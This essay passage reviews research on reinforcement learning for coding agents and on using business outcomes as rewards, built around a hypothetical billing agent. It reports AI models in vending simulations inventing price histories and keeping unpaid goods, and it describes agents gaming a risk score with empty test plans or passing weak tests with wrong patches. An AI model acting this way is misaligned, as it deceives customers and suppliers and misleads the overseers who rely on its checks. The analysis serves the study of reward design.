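Even if the hierarchy is real, reinforcement learning may not produce it. Wang and colleagues say that it comes from pre-training, because the human-written solutions in the training data already move between strategy and detail. In their account, reinforcement learning rediscovers this structure and uses it.

Other experiments support the view that training mostly brings out existing skills. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer can make it perform nearly as well as its reinforcement-trained counterpart. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect on their harder problems, where starting the answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports recovering most of the gain by steering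 a base model's internal activity on 5% to 12% of tokens, and concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has.

Success rates over many attempts support the same conclusion. In a larger run, Zhang and colleagues' trained copy solved 19.8% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 10.3% for the original model. With 256 attempts each, the trained copy solved 61.4% and the original solved 61.6%. The original model could evidently reach about as many correct answers, but it reached them less often. Some of those answers may have been luck. Qu (2026) cautions in *Primitives and Paths* that enough attempts can produce a correct answer by accident when there are few possible answers.

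The strategies a model has before reinforcement learning also limit what the training can select. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that first learned to reason forwards from the facts, backwards from the goal, or both ways. Accuracy on harder problems levelled off at about 60% for models trained only in the forward strategy and 50% for those trained only in the backward one. The model trained in both learned to pick the better one. *rSIM* (2025) reports that models with half a billion parameters, which showed no reasoning strategies at the start, gained little from reinforcement learning.

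*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) differs from Wang and colleagues on which skill improves. It separated planning from execution in mathematics and found that reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve. The models still could not solve problems that required unfamiliar plans. The two studies used different models and definitions of planning, so neither refutes the other, but together they leave it uncertain whether better planning is the main benefit of this training.

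There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can create new combinations of old skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained only by reinforcement learning solved games with more numbers than those in training, and games whose solutions had a structure not seen in training. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a model trained on separate skills did not learn to combine them unless it was also trained on tasks that required the combination.

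Qu argues that the answer to this dispute depends on what the base model can do. If the model sometimes solves the whole task, reinforcement learning makes success more frequent. If it can do each part but rarely puts them together, reinforcement learning may teach the combination. If it lacks some of the parts, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments, small models that could do every part reliably still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of how to combine the parts was enough for them to start improving.

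This is a sensible way to reconcile the results, and it separates general habits from company-specific facts, both of which the billing agent needs. A model trained on millions of code changes has probably seen programmers check how a system treats existing customers before changing it, and a suitable reward could make the model do this more often. But if the company's rule that customers keep their discounts appears nowhere in the repository or the model's training data, reinforcement learning cannot bring it out.

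### Reinforcing plans instead of words

GRPO and HICRA still update the model one token at a time, so the planning phrases don't shorten the chain of decisions that either method has to assign credit to. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tried reinforcing whole plans instead.

In their navigation tasks, a simulated agent had to visit coloured locations in a set order while avoiding walls. The agent either moved on a grid or controlled the joints of a four-legged robot. The researchers first trained a model to predict the next move of expert agents. They did not give it the experts' destinations, but a simple classifier could identify the current destination from the grid model's internal activity. Learning to predict single moves was therefore enough for the model to represent longer-term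 goals.

The researchers then froze this model and added a second network, the metacontroller, which steers the model by changing its internal activity. At each moment it combines its current instruction with a newly proposed one:

zₜ = β × z̃ₜ + (1 − β) × zₜ₋₁

zₜ₋₁ is the previous instruction, z̃ₜ is the new proposal, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the metacontroller sets. The previous instruction continues when β is near 0, and the new one replaces it when β is near 1. The metacontroller learned to switch when the expert turned to a new destination, although nobody had labelled those moments. Each instruction came to mean something like "go to blue", which the frozen model carried out over many moves.

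Finally, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to the choice of instructions. The new tasks were longer and combined destinations in unfamiliar orders, and the agent earned a reward only if it completed the whole sequence. GRPO, applied to individual moves, began with about one success in a million attempts and learned nothing. Reinforcing the instructions led to a high success rate on both the grid and robot tasks.

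In one comparison, learning failed when the metacontroller had to issue a new instruction at every step, so instructions had to last for many moves. In another, it failed when the researchers trained the metacontroller and the model together from the start. The useful plans came from pre-training, and the method worked only if later training left them intact.

This is the best evidence that a hierarchy can make a late reward usable. But reinforcement learning didn't create the hierarchy here either, since it only trained the system to choose among plans that the model and the metacontroller had already learned. The tasks also had clearly separate destinations, marked by coloured squares, while a repair to a billing system has no such markers to show where one plan ends and the next begins. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their setting is controlled, and leave larger models and language-based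 reasoning to future work.

Developers can also impose a hierarchy on a language model. *HiPER* (2026) has an agent state a plan and then carry it out, and assigns credit to the two levels separately in training. This did better than the other methods tested on the household chores of ALFWorld. Yet asking an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters to plan first lowered its success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%, possibly because it was poor at following instructions. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the decision to run code from the writing of it, which improved scores on mathematics problems by about two points. These gains come from structures that people designed, so they don't show that a hierarchy emerges in training.

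### A good planner with the wrong goal

If a later method did for coding agents what Kobayashi and colleagues did for navigation, so that the billing agent made five choices of plan instead of 100 separate steps, the agent would need far fewer attempts to learn which choice caused a failure. But the first wrong invoice would still go out a month later, because making fewer decisions doesn't shorten the delay after the last one.

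Hierarchical reasoning can't correct the reward either. The tests pass when the new price comes from the public list, so an agent trained on them could learn this as a reusable plan and apply it to renewals and refunds too. If the reward reflected the lost discount, the same training could teach the agent to check what the customer already pays in all of these tasks.

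## Whether business outcomes can serve as a reward

The subscription company could reward its agent for fewer incidents, lower costs or more revenue after release, instead of for passing tests. This reward would reflect the lost discount even if nobody had thought of the discounted customer who upgrades, because the refunds and cancellations would eventually appear in the accounts. Whether a model could learn from such a reward depends on how often the outcome occurs, how much its size varies, when it arrives and what else affects it.

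### How rare incidents are

Most changes cause no incident. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of about two outages per thousand changes at Meta. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Prime Video, reports that about 5% of changes cause incidents. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in what each company counts as an incident.

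Suppose a new checkpoint lowers the incident rate from 1.0% to 0.9%. To detect the improvement, the company needs roughly this many changes from each of the two versions:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. The factor 7.85 gives the company an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of seeing one that doesn't exist. For 1.0% and 0.9%, n is about 148,000. Other rates give:

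| Incident rate | Changes per version to detect a fall of a tenth | Changes per version to detect a fall of a half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Prime Video) | 28,000 | 900 |
| 1% | 148,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.2% (Meta) | 744,000 | 23,500 |

Rarity is a much bigger obstacle for a small company than for a very large one. A company that makes 100 changes a week would need 57 years to detect the fall from 1.0% to 0.9%, but less than two years to detect a fall to 0.5%. Meta's engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day, so Meta could collect the 1.5 million it needs within months.

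Training doesn't need statistically significant results at every update, since many small, noisy steps can add up. But at a 1% incident rate, most groups of eight would contain no incident and would give GRPO no learning signal, even if the company could deploy eight versions of the same change.

### Large losses that seldom happen

Counting incidents gives a misprinted invoice the same weight as a week without service. Weighting incidents by their cost would fix that, but much of the total cost may come from events too rare to appear in the data.

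Suppose the agent gets into the habit of skipping a slow backup before it alters the customer database. This saves $20 a change, but once in 10,000 changes it destroys records at a cost of $1 million. The risk costs an average of $100 a change, so the habit loses the company $80 a change overall. Yet the chance of seeing no loss in 1,000 changes is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 = 0.905

Nine times out of ten, the company would see $20,000 in savings and no harm, and training would reinforce the habit.

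GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale. If one attempt in a group of eight loses money and the other seven break even, the losing attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it lost $1,000 or $1 million. Without the division, one huge loss can dominate the update.

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, encountered the second problem. They trained a model to buy produce for a simulated wholesaler and counted any attempt that crashed as a $65,000 loss. When the reward was profit in dollars, a single crash made the completed attempts in its group look excellent, even if they had earned $3,000 less than the earlier run they were meant to beat. The share of attempts the model completed fell from 100% to 69%. With a reward of 1 for beating the earlier run's profit and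 0 otherwise, the share was 94%, although the two training methods also differed in other ways.

A win-or-lose reward makes training more stable by ignoring how much the agent wins or loses. It would favour skipping the backup, because skipping it comes out $20 ahead in 9,999 changes out of 10,000.

### Results for an old model

A customer who receives a wrong invoice might cancel about 60 days after the change. If the company released a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor has done, the model that made the change would be 288 checkpoints old by then. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, even attempts from a slightly older version of the model hurt training.

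A standard correction weights each old attempt by the probability that the current model would produce it, divided by the probability that the old model would. These weights become extreme for long attempts. If the current model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% less likely, the attempt's weight is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004, so the attempt has almost no effect on the update.

The company could instead keep one model in service until its results are in, which would allow about six updates a year. ThinkingBox's 50 training steps would take more than eight years at that rate.

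### One result with many causes

During those 60 days, the company may also release hundreds of other changes and raise its prices, and a competitor may close. Its revenue reflects all of these. Suppose a good patch adds $500 to monthly revenue, which otherwise varies with a standard deviation of about $50,000. Detecting the patch's effect by comparing months with and without it would take about 157,000 months of each.

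More data won't solve this problem if agents and people do different kinds of work, as field studies of AI-written code illustrate. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 3.52 million changes at Google from April 2025 to April 2026. Engineers reverted AI-written C++ changes about 0.9 times as often as human ones. But the AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often and received 1.92 times as many review comments that the author had to resolve before submitting. Over the year, functions written mostly by AI grew to use about 5% more computing and 8% more memory than those written mostly by people.

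A reward based on reverts would therefore favour the AI-written code, while one based on computing costs would favour the human code. Neither comparison shows that AI authorship caused the difference. The median AI-written change altered 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human change, and engineers may give AI tools different tasks. Tran and colleagues accounted for factors such as change size, but they caution that the study is observational.

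Research on public repositories is similarly hard to interpret, and Rahman and colleagues review the conflicting findings. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of needing a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones. Xia and Miller found that programmers replaced lines of agents' code about as soon as lines of human code, but corrected them at a 49% higher rate. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result for corrections depended on how software classified the purpose of each later change.

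Industry reports describe worse results. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), based on two years of data from 22,000 developers, reports that bugs, incidents and rework are rising faster than output. *AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* (Tarre, 2026) reports a New Relic survey of 200 American technology decision-makers, 78% of whom said incidents increased once AI-generated code went live. Both companies sell tools for monitoring software or its development, and the survey relies on respondents' impressions. More code would also bring more incidents even if each change were as safe as before.

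### What a randomised comparison can settle

A company can remove most of this confounding by assigning each new task at random to one of two checkpoints. Price rises, competitors and difficult tasks then affect both checkpoints equally on average. If one checkpoint still causes more incidents than chance would explain, the company can keep the other.

The comparison is imperfect because both checkpoints work on the same product, so a fault introduced by one can break the other's changes. Assigning each service to only one checkpoint reduces this problem but leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

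Even a perfect comparison can't score individual actions. If each of the 148,000 changes per checkpoint took 100 steps, the comparison would reduce each checkpoint's 14.8 million steps to one incident rate. It could show that the second checkpoint is safer, but it couldn't show that taking the new price from the public list caused the overcharging. A company could still improve its model by trying variations and keeping the better ones, but each trial would need almost 300,000 changes to detect a difference this small.

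With enough customers, a company can test a single change by giving it to a random half of them. According to Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, online platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. Such an experiment scores one trajectory, which makes it much more useful as a reward. It still wouldn't identify which step in the trajectory caused the result, and if the company tested the billing patch this way, it would overcharge real customers during the experiment.

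### Training on clicks

Advertising suits this approach better than software does. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests new wording for advertisements. Advertisers had often run several texts with the same image, title and target audience, so the researchers could attribute a difference in clicks to the wording. They used pairs of these texts to train a reward model, then trained AdLlama against it with reinforcement learning. The reward model could score new texts during training without anyone having to see them.

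In a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 advertisers, those given AdLlama, a model trained by reinforcement learning on past click rates, got a 6.7% higher click rate than those given a model trained to imitate selected advertisements. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on past commercial results can improve a commercial measure in live use. However, the other model didn't learn from past click rates, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the click data and how much from reinforcement learning.

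Clicks are also a proxy for purchases, which Jiang and colleagues say are the real goal. They used clicks because purchases were too rare and the data too noisy.

Other commercial systems have used similar rewards. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a model that ranks sales leads, with a reward based on which leads become customers and how quickly. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model whose original reward was often the same for every attempt in a group. The developers replaced it with scores from the ranking model that already selects what users see. There appears to be no published case of a coding agent trained on incidents, reverts or revenue.

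### Early measures in place of late ones

Statisticians call an early measurement that stands in for a later one a surrogate outcome. The classic condition for a valid surrogate, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, is:

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and A is the choice being tested, such as which patch a customer received. The condition means that once you know the early measurements, also knowing the patch doesn't help you predict the outcome. A company can then use past records to calculate a surrogate index, which is the average long-term outcome for customers with the same early measurements.

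*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further assumptions. The first is that no hidden factor influences both who gets the patch and what happens to them, which random assignment ensures. The second is that early measurements predict the later outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the past records.

For the billing patch, the early measurements might be support calls and refund requests in the week after an invoice. If the overcharge were too small for customers to notice until they reviewed their spending at the end of the year, those measurements would look the same for both patches. Prentice's condition would then fail, because the choice of patch would still affect who cancels.

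In practice, early measures often work well. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 A/B tests at Netflix and found that conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days about 95% of the time. But the 14-day data identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. The overall agreement may be high partly because many tests show no clear effect at either point.

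A good surrogate index can also do better than raw early revenue. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways to choose which customers to target. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Targeting based directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing approach.

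Sigerson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, report that a change rarely helps in the short run but hurts in the long run, or the reverse. Pricing is one of the exceptions, so short-run results may be a poor reward for a billing agent. Content quality is another. Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

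These companies mostly use early measures to judge changes that people designed for reasons other than raising those measures. Training a model on such a measure would reward anything that raises it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a team that learns that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and so sends users a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts much about day 60. Past records then can't be used to predict the long-term result of the new experiment, and a company could discover this only by continuing to run some long experiments.

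Meta has a surrogate for outages, a score that estimates the risk of a new change before release. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce this score using changes that had caused severe faults. According to Liu and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes by this score include over 40% of those that cause outages. Out of 100,000 changes, 200 would cause outages, and about 80 of these would be among the 10,000 riskiest. The riskiest changes therefore cause outages about six times as often as the rest, but more than 99% of them don't cause one.

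Meta uses the score to hold back risky changes or ask for more checks. As a training reward, it would be quick and informative on average, but an agent could learn to make its changes look safe. For example, the tool warns that a two-character test plan is too simple. An agent could respond by writing a longer plan and still test nothing.

### Turning an incident into a test

Another approach can work with a single incident instead of thousands, because an engineer works out the cause. Once a customer complains, the engineer traces the overcharge to the price list and adds a test in which a discounted customer upgrades mid-month. The test runs in seconds on all eight attempts, and every later checkpoint can train on it. The company can also give more weight to tests for faults that would cost more.

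Tran and colleagues offer indirect evidence that lessons from production can help a model. They found that AI-written code often copied data unnecessarily, among other wasteful patterns, and then had a coding agent rewrite 50 C++ functions. Telling the agent about these patterns reduced the related warnings by 11.1% and raised the average efficiency score from 0.29 to 0.39. A score of 0.5 would mean the new function was as efficient as the original, so the rewritten code was still less efficient on average. They put the advice in the agent's instructions and did not train the model on it.

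Finding the cause of an incident still takes a lot of work. Liu and colleagues tested software that highlights the two most suspicious blocks of code in a change. For 54% of the changes that had caused real outages, the highlighted blocks covered the lines that experts blamed. The blocks made up 26% of the changed lines on average. That narrows the search, but an engineer still has to confirm the cause. Unless somebody foresees the danger of skipping backups, the company gets a test for it only after losing $1 million.

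### Benchmarks that count money

Some benchmarks put a price on an agent's work without measuring what the work was worth. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) contains over 1,400 freelance jobs from Upwork that paid more than $1 million in total. The agent writes code in some jobs and acts as a manager in others, choosing the best technical proposal. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, which would have earned it $403,000. Coding models have improved greatly since then.

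In the coding tasks, the pay is what a client offered for the job, and the agent earns it if its patch passes the tests. If the billing issue paid $1,000 and the tests didn't check the discount, a patch that got the discount wrong would still earn the full amount. Using the pay as the reward also wouldn't change what the agent learns from that issue under GRPO, which gives a passing patch the same advantage whether it earns $1 or $1,000.

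Some simulations score agents on the business results of their actions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. *AutoVend* (2026) lists similar simulations, including online shops and a supermarket.

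High profits in these simulations sometimes come with bad conduct. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories when negotiating with suppliers, while GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of a version with competing agents. The agents had been told to make money, and nothing suggests that their developers had trained them on this benchmark. But training on profit would reinforce such conduct unless the simulated suppliers and customers took their business elsewhere in response.

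### Learning from simulated profit

Bansal and colleagues built that kind of response into their produce business. A restaurant that receives less than it ordered cuts its later orders, and the effect builds up over weeks. The agent can prevent this by paying about two and a half times the wholesale price for emergency stock. The researchers tested 16 leading models, and only three made more money on average than a simple fixed buying rule.

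To train Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers restored a business to its exact state on a morning between days 60 and 85 of a 90-day quarter. The model ran the business from there to the end of the quarter four times, with the same random events each time, so the runs differed only in the model's decisions. Training consisted of just four updates, each based on 16 attempts.

The researchers then tested the model on a business it had never seen, using the same instructions before and after training:

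| Result over 12 simulated quarters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times per quarter the agent withdrew protection from customers | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 | 1 |

The average improved by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The model did become much more consistent about protecting customers, which suggests that a reward based on profit can teach an agent to act on delayed consequences. But it protected them expensively, spending $11,868 a quarter on emergency stock, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190. Often it could have ordered the goods earlier from a wholesaler.

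A software subscription company would need to simulate customers who use the patched product, receive invoices and decide whether to stay. Bansal and colleagues could base shoppers' demand on public sales data, but they had to specify how quickly customers would cut their orders. The subscription company would also have to specify how many customers leave after an overcharge, and its best evidence for that number would be its own past billing mistakes.
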